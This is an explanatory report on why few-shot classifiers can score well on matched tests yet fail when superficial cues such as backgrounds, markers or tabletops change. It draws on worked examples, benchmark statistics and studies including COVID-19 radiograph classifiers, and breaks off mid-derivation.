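# Why classifiers learned from a few labelled examples can look reliable yet break under small changes in the input

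## What is a classifier learned from a few examples, and what is a superficial cue?

A few-shot classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs, such as photographs, sound recordings or text, into classes from a handful of labelled examples of each class, often between one and sixteen. Such classifiers are useful where labelling is expensive or examples are scarce, as with rare species. They work because a large network, already trained on other data, turns each input into a compact description, and the new examples are needed only to separate the classes. But a handful of examples can seldom show everything that might vary, so a classifier may learn a pattern that holds only among those examples.

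Suppose someone takes ten photographs of two mugs, five of each. One mug has straight sides and always stands on an oak desk. The other has a round belly and always stands on a white kitchen table. A classifier learns from these ten photographs and then sorts forty new ones without a mistake, with each mug in its usual place. When someone swaps the mugs and takes more photographs, the classifier gets every one wrong because it had been using the tabletop to identify the mug. Its earlier answers couldn't have revealed this, since a rule about tabletops and a rule about mugs give the same answers on all fifty of the original photographs.

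The shape of the mug is a core feature, a property that makes something a member of its class. The tabletop is a superficial cue, a property that goes with a class in the examples at hand but does not make something a member of it. The forty photographs from the familiar tables make up a matched test, in which the superficial cues go with the classes just as they did during learning. In a mismatched test, those cues are absent or go with other classes. A rule that uses only the tabletop scores zero when the mugs trade places, but about half on a third table, where it can only guess.

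Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it guessed at random when position no longer matched class. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule. The outcome also depended on the type of network, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used the position rule.

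### The usual set-up

In the classic setup, a network first learns from many labelled examples of a set of classes called the base classes. The trained network, called the backbone, turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features. A decision rule, called the head, then turns the features into a class. The classes of real interest are not among the base classes, and the classifier must learn them from a small set of labelled examples, the support set. It is then tested on further examples of the same classes, the query set. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) defines an N-way K-shot task as one whose support set holds K examples of each of N classes. The two mugs make a 2-way 5-shot task.

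The result on a single task depends heavily on which classes and pictures are drawn, so researchers average results over many tasks. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes with 600 pictures each. They used 64 classes as base classes, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing. For each of 600 tasks, they drew five of the 20 test classes at random, with one or five support pictures and 16 query pictures per class.

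Today the backbone is usually a network that someone has already trained. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses networks such as CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on images paired with text, and keeps them frozen, so their weights don't change. Its benchmark covers eleven image collections, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite pictures, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 shots. With such a backbone, the distinction between base classes and new classes is less clear, because researchers can rarely guarantee that a supposedly new class, such as mugs, never appeared in the earlier training data. Researchers use a similar method with language models. They record a model's internal activations while it processes a text and train a small, usually linear classifier on them, called a probe.

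### Three ways to learn from the support set

The simplest decision rule compares a new input with an average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class k by a prototype, the mean of the features of its support examples:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

Here S_k is the set of support examples of class k, and f(x) stands for the features of input x. A query goes to the class with the nearest prototype. With squared Euclidean distance this amounts to a linear classifier, as one sees by multiplying out:

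$$-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + 2\,c_k\cdot f(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it does not affect the comparison. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features, with weights 2c_k, plus a constant.

Averaging weakens whatever varies among the five photographs of a mug, such as the camera angle, and keeps whatever they share, including the tabletop. For example, a backbone with only two features, one for the mug's shape and one for the table, might map the straight mug on oak to (1, 3) and the round mug on a white table to (−1, −3), so that these are also the two prototypes. The straight mug on the white table then maps to (1, −3). Its squared distance is 36 from its own prototype and 4 from the wrong one, so the classifier labels it as the round mug. On a grey table with a table value of 0, the squared distances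 are 9 and 13, and the classifier labels the straight mug correctly. A classifier can therefore rely heavily on a superficial cue and still pass a test that only removes that cue.

In 2017 the method of Snell and colleagues reached 68.2% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet and 49.4% with a single shot, where guessing gives 20%. Backbones have improved greatly since then, but the decision rule is still in use. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) describes it as convenient because it needs no training when new classes arrive and leaves fewer settings to choose. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses it as a baseline and notes that it often beats more complex methods. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses a version that also draws on text, mixing the average of the image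 features with the average of the features of phrases like "a photo of a mug". The oak desk does not enter the text average, although the backbone may add its own associations.

A second way is to freeze the backbone and train a linear layer on the support set. Training adjusts the layer's weights until it classifies the support examples correctly, so the weights need not follow the class averages. The layer can use any combination of features that separates the ten photographs, including the tabletop, which separates them perfectly. Chen and colleagues found a variant of this method competitive with the specialised methods of the time. The plain version did better than the specialised methods when the base classes were everyday objects and the new classes were bird species.

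The third option is to adjust the whole network, including the backbone. This gives the learner the most freedom, because a network has far more adjustable weights than ten photographs can determine. Snell and colleagues warn that naive retraining on so little data would overfit severely (fit accidental features of the examples). One remedy, MAML, trains on many small tasks beforehand to find starting weights that need only a few small corrections. This training can make adaptation quicker and steadier, but the ten photographs still don't include one in which the mugs have changed tables.

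### What makes a cue superficial?

Researchers use many terms when discussing classifiers that rely on superficial cues. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) say that "spurious" and "shortcut" mean largely the same thing, but that "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model easily comes to rely on.

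There is also no agreed definition, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers the reason was that it does not generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm and in 18% that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the causal definition that statisticians would expect.

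The most common idea is that a superficial cue fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues make this fairly precise by separating shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, whereas a shortcut works on those too and fails only on examples that differ systematically. This definition is close to what a user cares about, but it leaves open which differences count. Bell and Wang point out that if every conceivable change counted, every correlation would be spurious, because one can imagine conditions that break any correlation. For example, the tabletop is a good way to tell the two mugs apart as long as they never leave their tables.

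The causal definition seems to avoid this. Moving a mug to another table does not turn it into the other mug, so the tabletop is not causal, whatever happens to the mugs later. Yet Bell and Wang give an example against using causality as the only standard. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not cause tides, but it predicts them reasonably well, and the relation is stable. The causal definition is also hard to apply to archived photographs, because nobody can rearrange the scene to see what depends on what.

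Hermann and colleagues instead define a shortcut relative to the learner, as a feature that is more available than the core feature (easier for the model to extract) but less predictive (a less reliable indicator of the label). They then measure how much more a trained model relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. This comparison is sensible because even the optimal classifier makes some use of the weaker of two correlated features. But the definition doesn't fit few-shot learning well. In the ten photographs, the tabletop is exactly as predictive as the shape, and it becomes less predictive only if we count photographs the classifier never received.

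Li and colleagues define shortcut bias using pairs of inputs on which two features disagree. For the mugs, these are two photographs of one mug on different tables, and two photographs of different mugs on one table. A classifier that uses only the tabletop gives different answers to the first pair and the same answer to the second. It is wrong both times and has the maximum bias of 1, while a classifier that uses only the shape has a bias of 0. The measure is usable, but it has the same limit, because the support set contains no such pairs and one has to take new photographs to get them.

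*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) describes a spurious attribute as one that is not essential to the class and occurs in only some of its examples. Its standard case is a tree branch behind a bird. The paper's formal conditions leave out "not essential" and require only that some examples of the class have the attribute and some lack it. Taken literally, they would include a bird's wing whenever a few photographs hide the wing. Whether an attribute is essential is a judgement about what the person who chose the labels meant, and Bell and Wang argue that such intentions, more than any property of the data, make a correlation spurious. That seems right, since if the labels had stood for "office" and "kitchen", the tabletop would have been a sensible thing to use and the mug would have been the superficial cue.

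This report is about natural changes, such as evening light, another lens or a different table. A separate line of research studies adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes a classifier fail by computing a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice.

### The network that learned the weather

The best-known example of a superficial cue is probably not true. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. It did very well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy weather instead of detecting tanks.

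Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions of the tank story and found no primary source for any of them. The earliest full version he found in print is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who call it a legend. In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus tells the story without calling it a legend. The versions disagree on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, whether they were photographed in sun or under cloud, and whether the mistake was discovered within hours or in front of generals.

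The story probably grew from a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterwards that it only distinguished bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention anyone checking this. Branwen guesses that the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who built a tank recogniser in the early 1960s. If so, Fredkin's objection was probably wrong. According to *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), their system first reduced each photograph to a 32-by-32 grid of black and white points with a Laplace filter, which responds to edges and discards overall brightness. Kanal later remembered that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal appeared.

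Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, because modern networks are first trained on huge collections of pictures by many photographers, where no single superficial cue works for long, and because developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures. This is a fair point about the sunny-day mistake, but it is weaker for few-shot classifiers, where the varied collection shapes only the backbone and the support set may still be one person's photographs from one afternoon.

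Branwen's page also records a case of this kind reported by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who needed photographs of 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, sorted into boxes by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects.

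## How can a high test score hide the fault?

People usually collect training and test examples together, then set some aside at random for testing. Any superficial cue that correlates with the classes in the training set then does so in the test set too. In the insect project, for instance, a test picture from the same box and the same day would show the same bubbles as the training pictures. Random splitting is a good way to catch a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it produces a matched test.

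Most collections contain some exceptions, though often too few to matter much in the total. Suppose 95% of the test images carry the usual cue and the classifier gets 98% of those right, but only 20% of the rest. Its accuracy is

$$0.95\times 0.98 + 0.05\times 0.20 = 0.931 + 0.010 = 0.941$$

or about 94%. A classifier that ignores the cue and gets 94% of both kinds right has practically the same score. Even one that got every exception wrong would score 93%. The difference appears only when the mixture changes: if half the images lack the usual cue, the first classifier drops to 59% and the second stays at 94%.

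A classifier can score well at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays by detecting the drains that doctors often insert to treat it. Such a classifier is of little use for patients who haven't been treated yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Their own linear classifiers, trained on the features of a frozen medical backbone, had a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But splitting a test by a cue requires reliable labels for that cue. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label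 "no drain".

### What can a small test establish?

Someone with few labelled examples can seldom spare many for testing. Suppose a classifier gets 20 test images out of 20 right. If its true error rate is e, the probability of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − e)^20. The largest error rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

At 95% confidence, a classifier that labels all 20 test images correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 14%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test images, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 images without a mistake.

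For the forty mug photographs in the previous section, the limit is about 7%, yet the classifier got every photograph wrong once the mugs had changed tables. The calculation was correct, but it applies only to later images from the same source as the test images. More photographs from the same two tables would only have lowered the limit further.

Even the matched score is unstable when the test set is very small. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes an experiment that scored one fixed classifier on many random test sets. With five test items, half of the scores were either 100% or below 80%.

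Often every labelled example goes into the support set, which leaves no separate test set. Cross-validation then estimates accuracy by holding back part of the support set, training on the rest, testing on the part held back, and repeating this with different parts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) compared such estimates with accuracy on much larger query sets. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, cross-validation with five parts tended to come closest. But for every combination of learning method and estimate tested, the estimate had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. The estimates were not much better for choosing between classifiers, since their rankings had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true rankings at best. With the mugs, cross-validation would probably have given a perfect score, because every photograph held back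 shows a mug on its usual table.

### Why are benchmark averages so precise?

Published results for few-shot methods look much more solid. They are averages over hundreds or thousands of tasks, usually with a margin of error below one percentage point. The usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks and T is the number of tasks. If σ is 10 points, 600 tasks give a margin of 0.8 points and 10,000 tasks give 0.2. The individual classifiers are no more alike than before. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, about a third still lie more than 10 points from the average, and someone who wants to tell two mugs apart has only one task.

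Shimabucoro and colleagues point out that an average score across tasks is a reasonable measure for a service that trains a separate classifier for each of its many users and can tolerate a few poor ones. It's a bad measure in medicine, where one task may be detecting one disease.

The margins are also narrow partly because the tasks reuse the same pictures. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a standard test collection of 840 pictures of textures. Each 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query pictures per class needs 100 pictures, so 600 tasks use each picture about 70 times on average. The margin then measures how much the result would change with new tasks from the same 840 pictures. When each picture could appear only once, which allows at most eight tasks, the margin for one method grew from 0.52 to 4.50 points. For a collection of millions of drawings,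 the margin shrank because there were enough drawings for far more than 600 separate tasks.

The way results are compared can change which method seems better. In one comparison on traffic signs, one combination of backbone and learning method looked better under the usual confidence intervals, but the other looked better when both were tested on identical tasks. Neither kind of interval accounts for pictures from a different source, so both can be narrow even when the classifier relies on a cue that runs through the whole collection.

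### How much depends on the support examples?

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, measured how much accuracy can vary when only the support examples change, using unaltered pictures. One of their benchmarks was CIFAR-FS, which has 100 classes with 600 small photographs each. In every 5-way task, they randomly split each class into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 query pictures.

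There are far too many possible support sets to try them all, so a greedy search optimizes one choice at a time. For a 1-shot task, it starts with a random picture of each class. It then tries all 400 candidates for the first class while keeping the other four pictures fixed, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy on the query pictures. It does the same for each of the other classes, and repeats the whole cycle until it has gone through all the classes three times. In one task, the worst picture of a snail brought accuracy down to 53.8%, the worst red pepper then brought it to 37%, and after the fifth class it was 2.9%. To find the best support set, the same search keeps the candidate that gives the highest accuracy instead.

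The table gives results for two methods. Prototypical networks compare each query with the class averages. MetaOptNet-SVM trains its backbone to work well with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Method on CIFAR-FS | Shots | Worst set found | Average of random sets | Best set found |
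|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 1 | 5.3% | 70.8% | 87.7% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 5 | 14.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 10 | 22.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| Prototypical networks | 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| Prototypical networks | 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |

The ranges were similar for the other four methods and the other two benchmarks. Many of the harmful pictures looked normal, so looking through the support set is not a dependable safeguard. In one of the worst sets, a greyscale plain and a mobile phone labelled "telephone" seemed questionable, but the snail and the bed didn't.

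However, the worst figures come from a deliberate search, so they don't measure how often a randomly chosen support set would fail. A 1-shot task has 400^5, or about ten trillion, possible support sets, and the search has to find only one that is bad. The 10-shot result needs fifty unfortunate pictures at once. Agarwal and colleagues say that such examples are not prevalent, and an average of 87% would be impossible if they were. In one 1-shot task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets that the search tried gave an accuracy below 50%, but a user choosing at random would get such a set much less often, because the search moves towards bad sets from the start.

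The experiment also doesn't show that superficial cues were responsible. Agarwal and colleagues explain the failures by the geometry of the features. With one example per class and 2,560 features, an example at the edge of its class can tilt the boundary badly. The features were good enough, since a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy in a task where the worst single examples gave 2.9%. A strange background might put a picture at the edge of its class, but they didn't test that. When they trained MetaOptNet-SVM on the worst support sets, its worst 1-shot accuracy rose from 9.7% to 93.5% on the classes used in training but stayed at about 5% on new ones.

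Random draws give a better idea of the ordinary risk, and recent results vary widely. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) tested a pretrained audio backbone with five random support sets of each size. The standard deviation was only about one point of macro-F1, a score that weights all classes equally, with either 1 or 50 examples per class. The choice of examples in a language model's prompt can matter much more. In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a Qwen model given randomly chosen examples found an average of 42% of the vulnerable code in one collection, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

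A steady overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models six times with different practice examples. About 26% of the answers changed at least once, though some would have changed anyway because the models' answers vary from run to run. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such variation in a sensible way. It uses 20 support sets for each number of shots and gives the average of the worst four beside the overall mean.

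### Equal scores, different classifiers

The same training procedure, run on the same examples, can produce classifiers that score about the same on the usual test but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different classifiers with about the same error on held-out data from the same source as the training examples.

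A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days, and also β = 0.45 with D = 4 days, so both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well. Both would also pass a test on other days from the same early period. But if everyone is susceptible at the start, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 12% in the second.

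In a larger experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The small differences in standard test accuracy did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

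Pixelation lowered the copies' scores by 56 points on average, and choosing a lucky seed would have recovered only a few of those points, so much of the damage was common to all the copies. Disagreement between copies is more informative when their scores are close. On ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two copies disagreed on 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 16% on the standard test.

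The pattern also appeared in systems closer to practical use. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

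In other cases the superficial cue does improve the score, so the best classifier on the usual test has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the picture. With the mugs, a classifier doesn't need the superficial cue, because shape alone is enough for a perfect score. The problem in that case is underspecification, which is more likely in few-shot learning because there are so few examples to rule out alternatives.

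In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons of medical-image classifiers whose accuracy varies by about one point between random seeds. With fewer than 300 test images, a classifier that led by 6 points still had more than a 5% chance of being no better than its rival. They based the assumed variation on studies with only a few hundred images, so the problem may be smaller for larger collections.

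Training many copies and keeping the best one isn't reliable either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer. For handwritten digits, copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 0.97, but for pictures of frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 0.31.

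### COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020 many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind and tested them on images from other hospitals. Their first dataset, assembled in a way common at the time, combined 408 radiographs of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. This is much more data than a few-shot classifier has, but it has the same defect as the mug photographs, because any difference between the two sources was also a difference between the classes.

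In the preprint by DeGrave and colleagues, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources as their training data, but 0.76 on radiographs from Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images instead had an AUROC of 0.995 on images from the Spanish sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. This second drop was less expected, because all the Spanish images came from one region and were published by one research team. But the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, those with it came from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

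A classifier's accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if it doesn't use superficial cues. For example, the patients may be less ill, or the labels may mean something different. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

They then altered individual images. Radiographs carry a small marker to show which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the second patient, the classifier's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to almost one half. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where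 they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimate sharply. These are only a few images, but they show directly that medically irrelevant details could change the result.

Even the score of 0.76 may overstate how well the classifier detects the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible cues, such as the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam, were recognisable in both datasets. If such a cue also goes with the disease at the new hospital, the external test is still partly a matched test. A mismatched test has to be designed around the suspected cue.

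In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the network's design had a limited effect, whereas better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every participating hospital contribute images both with and without the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later check of four datasets, supports this emphasis on data collection. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the class in COVIDx, an early public dataset computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other cues.

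Superficial cues were only one reason for the high early scores. According to *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, a 2025 review, many early accuracies of 95% to 100% were probably wrong because researchers had used test images during training. That mistake is easier to correct than a reliance on superficial cues, since a properly separated test set from the same source is enough to expose it.

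A classifier can still perform well at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one American hospital to detect several chest conditions, then tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. Each comparison covers the same conditions at the original hospital and the new one.

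But AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, and a hospital also needs a threshold above which it treats an image as positive. The same network, using thresholds chosen at the original hospital, detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) there but less than 1% at Stanford. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82.

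## Why does learning settle on a superficial cue?

With few examples, a cue can match the classes purely by chance. Suppose there are two classes with K images each, and half of all images have some irrelevant property, such as a shadow on the left. The property separates the classes perfectly if every image of one class has it and every image of the other lacks it. Either class can be the one that has it, so the probability is

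$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2K} = 2^{1-2K}$$

For five images per class, this chance is only 1 in 512 for each property, but an image has many properties. The backbone used by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, produced 2,560 features. The table shows how many of 2,000 independent properties would, on average, separate the two classes.

| Images per class | Probability for one property | Expected number among 2,000 |
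|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 250 |
| 3 | 1 in 32 | 63 |
| 5 | 1 in 512 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.004 |

With five images per class, there is a 98% chance that at least one property separates the two classes perfectly, and about 39 more would get nine of the ten images right. The table gives only a rough idea of the problem, because real features overlap and vary in degree, and rare properties are less likely to separate the classes. For example, a property found in 10% of images separates two classes of five only about once in 85,000 cases.

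A linear layer can fit the support set even if no single feature separates the classes. With nine or more features, some linear rule can separate ten images however they are divided into two classes, unless the images happen to line up in a special way. A perfect fit to a small support set is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the right features.

Accidental cues become rarer very quickly as examples are added. *A Study on Representation Transfer for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) offers some evidence. When training a linear layer to recognise new classes such as sheep, it adds 1,000 random images from the backbone's earlier training data as extra classes. Some of these show sky, as the sheep examples do, so the layer can no longer treat sky as a sign of sheep. Most models improved clearly with one example per class and less with five. This fits the idea that many of the cues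 were accidental, although extra data usually helps most when there is little to begin with.

Taking more photographs of the same kind removes accidental cues but not systematic ones. If the photographer always puts one mug on the oak desk, the desk separates the mugs perfectly in ten photographs and in a thousand. Sometimes the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy even grows with more labelled examples.

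### How strong does a cue have to be?

A classifier that compares distances to prototypes can fail as soon as the cue is stronger than the core feature. Suppose the backbone gives each image one value for the core feature and one for the cue, and the two prototypes are (a, b) and (−a, −b). For a query with values (x, z), the comparison of squared distances reduces to the sign of

$$a\,x + b\,z$$

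An image without the cue scores a², which is always positive, and an image with the other class's cue scores a² − b², which is negative whenever b is larger than a. In the earlier mug example, the shape had a = 1 and the tabletop had b = 3, so the straight mug on the other mug's table scores 1 − 9 = −8.

A few exceptions in the support set don't help much. If one of the five photographs of each mug shows it on the other's table, the average table value falls from 3 to 1.8, and the straight mug on the wrong table scores 1 − 5.4 = −4.4. With two exceptions out of five, the average is 0.6 and the score is −0.8, so the mug is still misclassified. An even number of photographs of each mug, half on each table, would cancel the cue.

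The classifier failed both because the tabletop was correlated with the class in the support set and because the backbone made the tabletop three times as prominent as the shape.

### Cues from the backbone

A backbone learns which differences to emphasise from its own training data, before anyone has chosen the new classes. *HSFM* (2026), a method for making classifiers more robust, starts from the idea that ordinary backbones record both objects and backgrounds, and that the linear rule on top may be at fault. If so, a better rule could fix the problem without changing the backbone.

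This works only if the backbone still records the core feature, because no decision rule can recover what the backbone has dropped. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, and finds that the damage is spread over all the layers. Shallow layers mostly add the superficial cue, while deep layers mostly lose the core feature.

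Retraining the backbone on the new examples may not remove an old cue. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from earlier training tended to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit such biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with almost no loss of accuracy. Both findings can hold because data that merely lacks a bias may do less to remove it than data chosen to counteract it. If the backbone is frozen, only the decision rule can be changed to correct the bias.

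A backbone can also mix the cue and the core feature in the same numbers. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) added a line to one colour channel of every training image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27% or more. The line was not correlated with class, but the channel also held a faint copy of the picture, so the network had learned to use that channel. When they removed the picture from the channel and left only the line, the brighter line did not reduce accuracy. A classifier can therefore fail when the cue changes, even if cue and class are uncorrelated in the support set.

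### Why use a cue that isn't needed?

The shape of the mug is enough to tell the two apart, so it isn't obvious why training should give any weight to the table. Nagarajan and colleagues studied this in deliberately easy tasks, where the core features completely determine the class and behave the same way in training and testing. The cue takes only two values, B and −B, is unrelated to the core features within each class, and has its own feature.

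Their main subject is the maximum-margin classifier, the rule that a support vector machine looks for, with its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, very long training of a linear layer with the usual logistic loss leads to the same rule. One can find it by looking for the smallest weights w for which every example satisfies

$$y\,(w\cdot x + b) \ge 1$$

where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b is here a constant.

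If every training image has its class's usual cue, the answer is easy to work out. Let m be the distance from the nearest examples to the best boundary based on core features alone. To get a share s of the required margin from the cue, the rule needs a cue weight of s/B, and it needs core weights of length (1 − s)/m for the rest. The squared length of all the weights together is

$$\frac{s^2}{B^2}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{m^2}$$

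which is smallest when

$$s=\frac{B^2}{B^2+m^2}$$

The cue's share of the margin is never zero, because using both kinds of feature always takes smaller weights than using one. For the mugs, B is 3 and m is 1, so 90% of the margin comes from the table. Swapping the cue subtracts twice its share, so the margin falls to 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

Exceptions should solve the problem, and in the mug example a single one does. If just one photograph shows the straight mug on the other table, the maximum-margin rule uses only the shape. (The prototype classifier, as we saw, still fails with two exceptions per class.) Yet trained classifiers often rely on a cue even when their training data contains plenty of exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this by what they call geometric skew:

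1. Separating more examples takes larger weights. A new example can only add a requirement, and larger collections probably contain more difficult examples. They confirmed the growth on handwritten digits and small photographs.
2. Separating all the examples by core features alone therefore takes large weights, with a total length of W_all.
3. The exceptions are few, so separating only these by core features takes weights of a much smaller length, W_min.
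4. A rule can use the cue for the majority and add just enough core weight to get the exceptions right in spite of the cue.
5. If W_min is small enough compared with W_all, this combination has smaller weights than a rule based on core features alone, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the cue.

With r = W_min/W_all and a cue of ±1, their theorem puts the cue's weight in the range

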